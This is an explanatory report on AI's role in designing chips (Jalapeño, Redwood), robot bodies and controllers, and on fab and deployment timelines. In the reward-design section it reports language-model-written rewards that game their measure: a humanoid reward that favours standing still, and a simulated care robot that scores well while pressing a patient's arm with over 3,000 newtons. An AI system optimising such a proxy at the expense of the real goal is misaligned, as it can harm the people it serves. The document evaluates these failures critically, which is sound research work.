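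The evaluation consisted of 9,881 scored runs across both tasks, both cores and different limits on how much a model could write. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores. When editing PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. The Russian report *OpenAI ускорила разработку чипов AMD* (2026) adds that GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are therefore better at the task, but a doubled average doesn't necessarily mean a core that is twice as fast, because failed designs count as zero and a model can also raise its average by failing less often.

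All five models scored higher when they designed a core from the specification than when they edited the existing code. This may be because they could choose a new pipeline instead of working around an old one. They may also have scored higher because they had less to build. According to OpenAI, a new core could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that contributed little to the score.

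The area limit was also very generous. A core twice as fast as the original but 15 times as large would beat one that was 1.9 times as fast and no larger. In an AI accelerator, where designers fit as many circuits as they can onto the silicon, the larger core would be a far worse choice. OpenAI acknowledges that the test would be closer to commercial design if the designs had to keep all the features, stay within a tighter area limit and meet timing after layout.

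These cores are far smaller and simpler than Jalapeño. OpenAI places them in the microcontroller class, the simple processors found in household appliances. VerCore, a core of broadly similar complexity, measures 70 by 70 micrometres without its memories. Jalapeño's main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print at once, roughly 26 by 33 millimetres. About 175,000 VerCores would fit into that area, even before accounting for Jalapeño's denser process. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 64 core slices, 216 gigabytes of attached memory and a power rating of 700 watts for Jalapeño. Jalapeño's designers had to coordinate the traffic between all these parts, a problem that hardly arises in a single small core.

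### Redwood

Redwood, from the Palo Alto startup Architect Labs, is closer to a real AI accelerator. It runs AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and an AI system then produced everything else in less than two weeks without human intervention, including the performance model, RTL, tests, proofs and software. When the architects changed the specification, the system checked the new design and had it running on hardware within 48 hours.

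The company reports that tests reached 95 per cent coverage in every block, meaning that they exercised 95 per cent of the block's code or listed situations. This does not mean that 95 per cent of the design is correct, because a test can exercise a circuit without detecting a wrong answer. The figure also depends on how complete the list of situations was.

Redwood exists today as a circuit on an AMD FPGA that runs at 250 MHz. A smaller version, Redwood Nano, runs language models with several billion parameters. This confirms that the design works on physical hardware, but Buntz (2026) explains in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that the company's advertised speed advantage over Nvidia relies on an estimate. Architect Labs measured the speed and power of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, then used measurements from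 the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it in an 8-nanometre process.

| | Jetson Orin Nano | Redwood on an FPGA | Redwood on 8 nm silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Commercial product | Working prototype | Not manufactured |
| Basis of the figures in the comparison | Measured | Measured, used to calibrate the estimate | Projected |
| Speed relative to the Jetson | 1 | No published comparison | 1.75 |
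| Power relative to the Jetson | 1 | No published comparison | About 0.53 |

A projection from an FPGA is reasonable, because the logic stays the same while custom silicon runs faster and uses less power. It can still be wrong about clock rate, memory or power consumption, which all depend on the final layout. Redwood would also face newer competition. Buntz reports that Nvidia plans to release a successor in the first half of 2027 with twice the performance of the current top version.

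Architect Labs also ran Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Redwood and had it help design the next Redwood. The company calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement. It is literally a feedback loop, but Qwen could have given the same help from an ordinary Nvidia GPU. The loop would speed up progress only if Qwen could do more or better design work on Redwood than on other hardware, and the company has not published a measurement of that.

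### Jalapeño's schedule

Jalapeño is the best available test of whether AI shortens the design of a large commercial chip. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Broadcom had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company believes that no high-performance chip of this kind has been developed faster. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months to the same tape-out, in November 2025. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, also gives 16 months, starting from a blank sheet.

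The figures fit together once each has a starting point.

| Reported time | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | First RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 |
| About 16 months | First hiring for the team, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 |
| Under 20 months | First architecture, autumn 2024 or later | First chips, May 2026 |

The February and autumn dates come from counting back from the end points. OpenAI's phrase "initial design" thus seems to mean the first RTL, which matches Tom's Hardware's description of the nine months. About seven months of hiring, planning and architecture came before that. Tom's Hardware also quotes OpenAI's Richard Ho as dating the start of "that work" to November 2025, which does not fit this timeline. He can hardly have meant the chip design as a whole, because finished samples were running in OpenAI's laboratory by June 2026.

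Ho compares the nine months with the 18 months to two years that such projects used to take, often while reusing parts of an older design. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team try out implementations, measure and verify them faster, and improve the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design.

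Several things besides AI also made the project faster, so it is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks. Broadcom, which has long experience, did most of the physical design. Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, a very strong team and pragmatic design decisions. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team had avoided difficult new technologies, such as stacking chips. The AI models were also much weaker than today's for most of the nine months, and the team began with o3-mini. OpenAI claims only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". There is no similar project without AI to compare it with, so nobody can say how many months the models saved.

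An upper limit on AI's contribution is easier to work out. The project took about 22 months, from mid-2024 to the first chips in May 2026. If the stage from RTL to tape-out had taken 18 to 24 months instead of nine, the project would have taken 31 to 37. Even if AI accounts for the entire difference, it shortened the project by 30 to 40 per cent, because hiring, architecture and manufacturing also took time.

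Shan and colleagues report that a revised version of the chip, already in the factory by August 2026, does about 25 per cent more work per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware considers this an unusually large gain for a revision and suspects the original design had oversights, though it does not know whether people or AI made them. A fast first tape-out is less of an achievement if it makes a second one necessary, but working samples let OpenAI begin writing software months earlier.

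### How much shorter the cycle could become

EDA software vendors want to make agents a routine part of chip design. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* reports that Synopsys introduced a program in 2020 that uses reinforcement learning to search for better design settings, followed in 2023 by an assistant that answers engineers' questions. In September 2026 the company announced AgentEngineer, a set of seven agents for long tasks such as verification and implementation, planned for release late that year. Cadence and Siemens also market design agents.

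Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys's tools directly. An engineer would give it a goal, such as lower power at the same speed, and review the result. This could remove much of the waiting between tool runs. The model would also have access to the commercial software that engineers already trust for sign-off, the final checks before tape-out. OpenAI used that software for Jalapeño, and Ho says there is no real alternative today.

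Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, now want to automate the whole chip design process. Their startup, Ricursive Intelligence, aims to cut design time from years to weeks, though this is still a goal and not a measured result. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asks what would happen if design took days. It argues that every day matters, citing reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost more than $10 billion in revenue.

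Redwood and VerTQ suggest that an FPGA prototype is already realistic in weeks or days. A large chip has to meet stricter requirements, and Ho does not promise to repeat even the nine months. He expects future chips to take less time than they would without AI, but doubts that OpenAI will complete fast projects back to back. The manufacturing and memory technologies that a better chip depends on would not be ready in time, and he sees no point in replacing a whole fleet of chips for a 2 per cent gain.

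## How AI designs robot bodies and controllers

A robot's body is harder to judge than a circuit, because how well a pair of legs works depends on the controller that moves them. A program that designs robots therefore has to search for a body and a controller together, which researchers call co-design. Animals' bodies and nervous systems evolved together, but *Identifying and Exploiting Structure in Robot Co-Design* (2026) notes that roboticists still typically design a robot's body and controller separately.

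### Why a new body needs a new controller

Suppose a walking robot has legs 20 centimetres long, and its controller swings each hip through half a radian (about 29 degrees) at every step. The foot then travels about

0.20 m × 0.5 = 0.10 m

If an engineer lengthens the legs to 30 centimetres, the same command moves the foot 15 centimetres, so it lands further ahead of the body. A leg that swings freely also behaves roughly like a pendulum, whose period grows with the square root of its length, so the longer leg takes about 22 per cent more time per swing. With the old controller, the robot may well fall over. The longer legs could still be the better choice, but finding out would require training a new controller for them.

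Larger changes to the body make the old controller unusable. A neural network trained for four legs takes a fixed number of sensor readings and produces a fixed number of motor commands, and adding a fifth leg changes both numbers. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem that forces resource-intensive retraining.

Some researchers reduce the amount of training needed by using a network that treats the robot as a graph of connected parts and can therefore control bodies with different numbers of limbs. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) reports that this sped up the search for good bodies. But Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* that a shared controller favours bodies it can already move well and copes badly with new ones. They consider separate training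 for each body the most reliable approach.

### A search inside a search

Separate training creates two nested searches. The outer search tries different bodies, and the inner search trains a controller for each one. If f(x, c) is the performance of body x with controller c, the aim is to find

the body x that maximises f(x, c*), where c* is the best controller for x

The program can't score a body properly until it has finished the inner search.

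The experiments by Song and colleagues give an idea of the cost. They simulate soft robots on a grid of five by five cells. Each cell can be empty, rigid, soft or one of two kinds of muscle, which allows over 10^17 bodies. The program tries 1,000 of them. Training each controller fully takes up to 3,000 iterations, where an iteration is a round of practice followed by an adjustment of the neural network:

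1,000 bodies × 3,000 iterations = 3,000,000 iterations

If one training run took an hour on one computer (an invented figure), the search would take about six weeks. More computers would shorten the search only up to a point, because each generation of bodies descends from the one before.

An obvious way to save time is to stop training early, and earlier studies commonly stopped after 1,000 iterations. Song and colleagues found that this selects the wrong bodies. They describe how a body's score rises during training with the formula

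score = A × tanh(α × C / 3,000)

C is the number of iterations so far, A is the highest score the body can reach, and α is how fast its controller learns. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off towards 1. The two bodies in the table are hypothetical.

| | Highest score (A) | Learning speed (α) | After 1,000 iterations | After 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
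| Body 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

A program that stopped at 1,000 iterations would keep Body 1 and discard Body 2, even though Body 2 is much better in the end. The team found real pairs like this. Among 250 of the best bodies, learning speed and highest score were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.05).

Their remedy, AdaControl, trains every body for 500 iterations and provisionally picks the survivors. If the survivors learn on average over 10 per cent faster than the population average, the program is probably favouring fast learners, so it trains all the bodies for another 100 iterations and picks again. Depending on the task, each body trained for an average of 584 to 1,064 iterations, 65 to 81 per cent fewer than full training, and the resulting robots were about as good.

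### Evolutionary search

The oldest method of automatic robot design imitates natural selection. In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures that existed only in simulation. Their jointed bodies and control networks changed together from one generation to the next. Some swam, and others crawled or hopped.

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, connected this kind of search to a 3D printer. Their robots consisted of bars, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons that control the motors. The process worked as follows:

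1. The program started with 200 empty designs, without a single bar or neuron.
2. It picked a design, with better ones more likely to be picked, and changed a copy at random. It might lengthen a bar, add a neuron or connect a neuron to a bar.
3. It simulated the changed design and measured how far its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of the neural network.
4. It put the new design in the place of an existing one and repeated the process for 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations.
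5. Another program turned a successful design into a solid model with ball joints, and the printer produced the whole body in one piece.
6. A person snapped in the motors and loaded the neural network onto a small computer.

Typically, nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a design first needed a neuron with a changing output and a motor connected to it. The final machines had about 20 building blocks. One was symmetrical, although nothing in the program required symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that a symmetrical robot is more likely to move in a straight line and therefore gets further.

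Evolutionary search can use any simulator and can add or remove whole limbs. But most random changes make a design worse, so the search spends most of its simulations on failures. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that evolving a robot that still works once built has taken days of supercomputing.

### Gradient-based design

Matthews and colleagues replaced random changes with calculated ones. If a simulator can work out that a robot's speed would rise slightly for every millimetre added to a leg, the program can lengthen the leg without trying out a shorter one first. It can do the same for hundreds of design variables at once:

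new value = old value + step size × (change in speed per unit of change in the variable)

Most simulators only predict how a robot will move. *Data‐Driven and Physics‐Informed Modeling Perspectives for Soft Manipulators* explains that a differentiable simulator also calculates the gradient, which is how sensitive the movement is to each variable. Developers train neural networks with the same kind of calculation.

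Gradients exist only for gradual changes, and a robot can't have half a leg more. The team solved this by carving the body out of a soft block with holes that can move, grow and shrink. The material gets lighter and softer from the edge of a hole towards its centre, so that a small shift of the hole has a small effect. The method has four steps:

1. The program scatters 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle at random over a block of 20 by 14 centimetres.
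2. It simulates the block as a collection of elastic particles and measures its average forward speed.
3. It works backwards through the simulation to calculate how the position and size of each hole, and the position of each muscle, affected the speed.
4. It changes all of them together and simulates the result.

If each position has two coordinates, the program adjusts 64 × 3 + 64 × 2 = 320 numbers in every round. After nine rounds, the robot had gone from barely moving to travelling half a body length, or about 10 centimetres, per second. The whole process took 26 seconds on a laptop, according to Northwestern University's *Instant evolution AI designs new robot from scratch in seconds* (2023).

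The method also worked from 99 other random starting points, and the average speed over all 100 was 0.45 body lengths per second. The program consistently produced bodies with two or three legs, although nobody had programmed it to make legs. Designing the shape and muscles together gave better results than designing them separately, at least for this kind of robot. When Matthews and colleagues fixed the muscles and let only the shape change, the average speed fell to 0.31, and when they fixed the shape and let only the muscles change, it fell to 0.08.

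The team built the first of the 100 designs. They printed moulds, cast the body in silicone with hollow chambers as muscles, and pumped air into it twice a second. It moved significantly further than a silicone robot with a random, unimproved design. That is an easy baseline to beat, and they did not compare it with a robot designed by an engineer. The robot also relied on air supplied from outside through a tube.

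In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) used gradients to train the controllers for many bodies in parallel, and evolution to make the structural changes for which there is no gradient. They built one of the resulting robots and found that it kept the behaviour it had in simulation.

### Language models that write rewards

Both methods need a person to define success. For walking, the measure can be distance or speed. A useful score for turning a cube with robotic fingers is harder to define. If the hand is rewarded only for complete success, it almost never receives a reward before it is trained, so it has little to learn from. Engineers therefore reward partial progress and adjust the reward formula by trial and error.

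Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way. Their system, also called Eureka, gives the job to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the robot can measure and do.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions as computer code.
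3. Reinforcement learning trains a controller with each of them.
4. The system scores the controllers on the real goal and records how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with these records, and writes 16 new versions.

One of the rewards it wrote, for turning an object to a target position, had the form

reward = 0.5 × (closeness to the target) + 0.3 × (closeness of the fingertips to the object) − 0.2 × (penalty for spinning too fast)

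Eureka does five runs per task, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions, for a total of 400. The team tested it on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robots, including four-legged robots, drones and hands. On 83 per cent of the tasks, Eureka's reward functions led to better results than those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the human-written reward functions, which makes the result more impressive, but Eureka could also try hundreds of reward functions and keep the best.

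A language model can still write a reward that looks sensible and teaches the wrong thing. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an example that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote for a humanoid robot. Its main terms are

reward = 3.5 × speed × uprightness × heading + 1.0 × uprightness + 0.8 × heading + 0.5 × height − 8 (if the robot falls and the attempt ends early)

There are further penalties for being too low, hopping and moving up or down. All the quantities in the main terms are at most 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 at every step. One that makes a clumsy first attempt to walk, with speed and uprightness at 0.5 and heading at 0.8, earns only 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 for moving forward and risks losing 8, so the robot may never learn to walk. A more successful reward for the same task had a separate term for forward speed that did not depend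 on the robot's posture.

Many systems have followed Eureka, but their developers tested them on different tasks with different language models. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared six of them under the same conditions. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and none of the other five consistently outperformed the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as giving the language model a summary of the results, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights in the reward formula instead of changing its structure.

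Two members of the team also watched recordings of the trained robots. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 controllers scored above 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. A simple hand-written program that hopped backwards scored about as well. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The movement ratings are subjective and come from only two people, but the force on the arm was clearly excessive.

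People therefore still have two jobs, defining success and tuning the system. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that most systems still need a person to supply a measure of success, and proposes LEARN-Opt, which would generate its own. *MAPL* (2026) notes that complex robot tasks still require substantial manual tuning.

### Language models that propose bodies

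A language model can also replace random mutation in an evolutionary search. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) describes two systems, RoboMorph and LASeR, in which a language model proposes new bodies and the system trains and scores them. LASeR also gives the model the designs and scores from earlier generations. A model trained on a lot of text about animals and machines should waste fewer attempts than random mutation.

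That advantage may be small. Song and colleagues compared LASeR with a simple evolutionary search that used AdaControl, on two tasks in which soft robots transport a box and one in which they cross a soft bridge. The simple search did about as well and found a wider variety of good bodies. LASeR trained each controller for 1,000 iterations, its original setting, so it may have discarded designs that needed more training, and it might do better with longer training. Still, scoring candidates accurately seems to matter at least as much as proposing good ones.

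Language models also struggle to choose between designs that perform almost equally well, which is what most decisions late in a search involve. When *Large Language Models as Natural Selector for Embodied Soft Robot Design* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could match soft-robot designs to tasks, the models showed some understanding of what makes a good design but had trouble with these close comparisons.

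A simulator can make up for this weakness. *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an elephant's trunk. The system translates each design's simulated behaviour into feedback for the language model, which revises the design. The model also receives a critique of the design's meaning and function, and comments from people. The team tested the approach in simulation and in the real world.

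*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* uses the language model earlier, to help write an engineering model of the design problem before the search for the best design begins.

### The sim-to-real gap

Lipson and Pollack measured how far their three printed robots moved and compared those distances with the simulation. They corrected the real distances for the printed robots' smaller size.

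| Robot | Simulated distance | Real distance | Real as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

Of the three robots, the one that performed worst in simulation performed best in reality. The other two covered less than half their simulated distance because their limbs slipped, which the simulator's friction model had not predicted. A thorough search for designs can make this problem worse, since designs that benefit from simulator errors score higher.

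One way to reduce the gap is to make the simulation and the real world more alike. Lipson and Pollack simulated only slow movements in which the robot stays balanced at every moment, because these are easier to predict. Matthews and colleagues changed the real world instead. They coated their robot and the ground with cornstarch to match the simulated friction and placed rails on both sides to keep the robot straight. This was a fair test of the design method, but few robots will work in conditions prepared to match their simulation.

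Another way is to adjust each robot after production. *Learning Soft Millirobot Multimodal Locomotion with Sim‐to‐Real Transfer* describes three tiny magnetic robots that were made by the same procedure but behaved differently because of small variations in manufacturing, handling and wear. The researchers tuned each robot's control settings separately, using data from simulations to get a better starting point.

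A third method, domain randomisation, trains the controller in many slightly different simulations. If the friction varies from one practice run to the next, the controller has to learn a way of walking that works on both slippery and rough floors, and the real floor is probably in between. Choosing how much to vary the simulations is difficult, because the controller fails in reality if they vary too little and may learn nothing useful if they vary too much.

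Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 choose the ranges:

1. GPT-4 writes reward functions as in Eureka, but with instructions to include safety, for example by penalising excessive force from the motors.
2. The system tests the resulting controller in simulations with different friction, weight, motor strength and so on, changing one quantity at a time. It notes the range in which the controller still works.
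3. GPT-4 decides which quantities to vary and how much, within those ranges. It produces 16 such sets.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a new controller for each set, and the researchers try all 16 on the real robot.

The experiment used the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that anyone can buy. Its task was to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track. The baseline was a controller trained with a reward and ranges that human researchers had designed.

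| Training method | Average speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Human design | 1.32 m/s |
| Eureka, without safety terms or randomisation | 0 m/s |
| DrEureka, average of 16 controllers | 1.66 m/s |
| DrEureka, best controller | 1.83 m/s |
| DrEureka without the tested ranges from step 2 | 0.09 m/s |

The average is the fairer comparison, because the team could identify the best controller only by testing all of them on the robot. On average, DrEureka's controllers were still 26 per cent faster than the human design. However, the human baseline was trained for a range of speeds, while DrEureka's controllers were trained for only one. The clearest warning in the table is that Eureka, which outperformed experts in simulation, produced a controller that could not walk at all on a real robot. Without the tested ranges, 15 of 16 controllers moved jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the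 motors' protective shutdown.

DrEureka also trained a robotic hand to turn a cube. On average, its controllers turned the cube 44 per cent further in 20 seconds than the human design did, but they dropped it sooner. There was no human design to compare with for a new task, walking on a yoga ball. The Go1 stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, with a person holding a loose strap, and for over four minutes in an outdoor test.

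Of the seven systems in the next table, researchers tested five on physical robots in the original studies.

| Work | What the program designed | Tested on a physical robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipson and Pollack | Body and controller | Yes, three printed robots |
| Matthews and colleagues | Body and muscles | Yes, one silicone robot |
| Strgar and colleagues | Body and controller | Yes, one robot |
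| Ma and colleagues, Eureka | Reward | Not in the original study; failed on the Go1 later |
| Ma and colleagues, DrEureka | Reward and randomisation | Yes, the Go1 and a robotic hand |
| Chen and colleagues, continuum robots | Body | Yes, real-world experiments |
| Song and colleagues | Body and controller | No, because building the robots would cost too much |

### What AI does for commercial robots

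In commercial robots, AI has made the most difference to the control software. The Go1 that walked on a ball was a standard Go1 running a new control program. A better controller is also quick to distribute, because owners can install it without replacing any parts.

People still design robot bodies. Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human designers had determined almost every detail of every robot built until then, usually over months or years. They also warned that their automated design method may not work for the metal parts and rotating motors that most commercial robots rely on. The method improved only the robots' speed, but a commercial product must also be reliable, safe and energy-efficient.

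So far, AI offers advice on individual parts. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* mentions experiments in which researchers asked a language model to pick components for a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Having AI pick a motor from a catalogue can save an engineer some time, but it does not produce a better motor. None of the systems in the table above designed a motor, a gearbox or a battery.

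Most co-design research also concerns robots that move around. A robot that builds other robots would mainly need to handle objects, and *Co-design is powerful and not free* describes systematic co-design for such tasks as still at an early stage. In one example it gives, researchers optimised a soft gripper's stiffness and grip together, and the result significantly outperformed manual designs in simulation and physical tests.

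### Whether AI-designed robots have made better robots

None of the AI-designed robots described here has helped design or make a better robot. Lipson and Pollack used the term "primitive replicating robot" for their evolutionary program and printer together, but the printer was a commercial product that the program had not designed, and a person fitted the motors. The resulting robots had no sensors and could only crawl. Song and colleagues also mention self-replicating systems made from biological material, but these make copies rather than improvements.

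The existing feedback runs through software. A better language model can write better rewards, which produce better controllers, but the robots contribute only test results to the next language model. *The science of soft robot design* proposes a loop that would include robots. A printer would make a soft robot, a second robot would test it, and the measurements would guide the next design. A testing robot designed by people would still speed up the work.

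Faster design alone would now save little time in making simple robots like these. Lipson and Pollack's printer took between 12 and 22 hours to make each body. If a robot takes 26 seconds to design and 12 hours to print, design accounts for about 0.06 per cent of the total time.

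## From a finished chip design to more computing power

A better chip design adds no computing power until a factory has made the chips and technicians have installed them. With current methods, this takes roughly 8 to 16 months from tape-out, and the new chips then replace older ones only gradually. AI can speed up some of this work, but most of the delay comes from physical steps and shortages that a better design doesn't remove.

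### From tape-out to a working server

The chipmaker first turns the layout into masks. In the fab, a machine coats a wafer with light-sensitive material and projects the pattern of one mask onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, add new material, and clean and measure the result. The fab then repeats these steps with the next mask. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps across 50 to 100 mask layers, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process* by Averroes, a company that sells AI inspection software.

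The number of layers gives a rough idea of the time. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, puts a 5-nanometre chip at about 100 layers:

100 layers × 1 to 1.5 days = 100 to 150 days

This fits the more recent figure in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), which gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process.

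Wafers spend most of that time waiting for a free machine, as the engineering website EmbeddedRelated explains. Fabs keep their machines busy because they are so expensive, and queues grow steeply as a machine approaches full use. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random processing times,

average time at a machine = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

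If processing takes an hour on average, a wafer spends five hours at a machine that is busy 80 per cent of the time, and ten hours at one that is busy 90 per cent of the time. A fab could therefore halve that time by running its machines at 80 per cent instead of 90, but it would make 11 per cent fewer wafers, which few fabs would accept during a shortage.

Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that plans to start mass production in 2027, promises to cut the 120 days to 50 by processing every wafer one at a time instead of in batches. It promises 15 days for urgent orders. It has not yet achieved either in mass production, but the 15-day target suggests that the processing itself takes only a small part of the usual time.

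After the last layer is added, the chips are tested and packaged, and an AI accelerator's package also holds its memory. Jalapeño's first chips arrived about six months after tape-out. If its wafers took the typical four months, making the masks, packaging and testing took about two months in total. Testing the samples, correcting the design and preparing new masks took at most another three months, since the revised version was in the factory by then.

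These figures make it possible to estimate a full timeline for a chip that needs one revision.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, packaging and testing of the first chips | 2 months | Jalapeño's six months, less wafer processing |
| Wafer processing for the first chips | 4 months | Typical time at 2 nm |
| Testing the samples, revision and new masks | 3 months | Jalapeño, May to August 2026 |
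| Wafer processing for the production chips | 4 months | Typical time at 2 nm |
| Packaging and testing of the production chips | 1 month | Assumed |
| Shipping and installation | 2 months | Assumed |
| Total | 16 months | |

A company that orders its production chips at tape-out, without waiting for samples, could have them running in about eight months, but one mistake could force it to throw away the whole stock. Both totals assume that the data centre already exists and has enough power.

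### Improvements that need a new process or a new fab

A new manufacturing process takes longer to introduce than a new circuit. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a process usually goes through about a year of risk production, a trial stage, before volume production begins. TSMC's next major process, A14, is scheduled to follow this pattern, with risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's results call of October 2026. TSMC first presented A14 in 2025, after years of research.

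New machines can take longer still. TSMC does not plan to adopt High-NA EUV, ASML's newest lithography technology, until 2030. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production by then. So if an AI system helped ASML design a better machine today, it might be years before AI could run on chips made with that machine.

Fabs are also slow to build. TSMC has finished building its second fab in Arizona and is installing the machines, with production due in the third quarter of 2027. Equipping and starting up the fab thus takes most of a year after construction ends. Robots might eventually shorten both stages.

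### What AI does inside a fab

AI helps make masks by speeding up computational lithography. The features of an advanced chip are so small that light blurs them, for example by rounding off corners, so software calculates a distorted mask whose blurred image has the right shape. This takes an enormous amount of computation. A neural network can reduce it by predicting the blur or proposing a good first version of the mask, and a slower physical simulation can then check the result. Even if masks could be made instantly, this would save only part of the two months in the first row of the table.

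In process control, a program uses measurements from one step to adjust the next. If a layer comes out 2 per cent too thick, the program might extend the etching that follows. Machine learning can also estimate the thickness from a machine's sensor readings, so the fab doesn't have to measure every wafer.

Fault detection can save more time. Averroes notes that defects rarely show up at the stage that caused them, and that a flaw in the original silicon crystal may go unnoticed until the electrical tests. Suppose a machine ruins a wafer at layer 20 of 100, and each layer takes 1.2 days. If nobody notices until the end, the fab carries the useless wafer through another

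80 layers × 1.2 days = 96 days

and the faulty machine may ruin many more wafers in the meantime. A program that recognises the fault in an image taken at layer 20 prevents this. If it raises the share of working chips from 80 to 84 per cent, the fab produces 5 per cent more chips with the same machines.

AI can also propose new materials, which someone then has to make and test. In July 2026, ATLANT 3D (2026), a Danish maker of equipment for depositing materials, announced that a large AI and cloud company had ordered one of its machines for this purpose. The customer's laboratory will work on materials for several uses, including semiconductors and chip packaging. ATLANT 3D calls the rapid testing of AI's predictions one of the greatest challenges in the field, though it has an interest in that view because it sells the testing equipment. The announcement reports no results from the machine.

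Fabs usually treat their defect rates as trade secrets, so outsiders can rarely tell how much AI has improved them. Better tools also don't necessarily speed up production. Robert Leachman, an expert on factory operations at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs and their tools had become much better, but that "it takes much longer to make chips". The complexity of chips and processes had grown faster than the productivity of the tools. AI may likewise let chipmakers attempt more difficult processes instead of finishing the existing ones sooner.

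### Why process research is harder to automate than circuit design

A language model that rewrites a multiplier gets an answer from design software, and it can try again at once. A process engineer who changes how the fab etches layer 50 may have to wait until the chip is finished to learn whether it works better:

50 layers × 1.2 days = 60 days

If each experiment depends on the result of the last, only six fit into a year. Engineers can shorten the wait by building just a few layers on a test wafer, and can try different settings on several wafers at once. AI could help by choosing better experiments, and if three rounds were enough instead of six, the work would take six months less. But every experiment occupies machines that could otherwise make chips for sale, and planning experiments faster does not shorten the time a wafer spends in the fab.

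Training data are also scarce. AI developers can record their own programmers at work, but a fab's recipes and defect records belong to the chipmaker, which has good reasons not to share them. Know-how that passes from master to apprentice, such as how to recognise a worn pump from the pattern of defects on a wafer, is even harder to collect. Forethought adds that chip research involves more varied tasks than AI software research, and for these reasons expects chip research to be automated later.

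One way around the data problem is to build a factory that records everything it does. Atomic Machines, a Californian startup that emerged in October 2026 with $250 million in funding, claims to have built one that makes tiny mechanical devices. Its founder, Jeff Holden, writes on X that the system measures the result of every manufacturing step and lets a part continue only if it meets the specification, which he calls deterministic control (Holden, 2026). The AI also runs its own experiments on the machines to produce more training data. The approach may not transfer easily to chips, because the company's devices have features a few thousandths of a millimetre across, hundreds of times larger than the smallest features of an advanced chip.

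### Did AI design a relay for AI data centres?

Atomic Machines' first product, PrimeSwitch, is meant for AI data centres, so it could be an early case of AI designing the equipment that AI runs on. It is a relay, a switch that can cut off the current when there is a fault. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* explains why data centres that move to 800-volt direct current might want one. Semiconductor switches open within microseconds but give off heat whenever current flows through them. Ordinary mechanical relays waste little power but take milliseconds to open, and a fault at this voltage can do damage before then.

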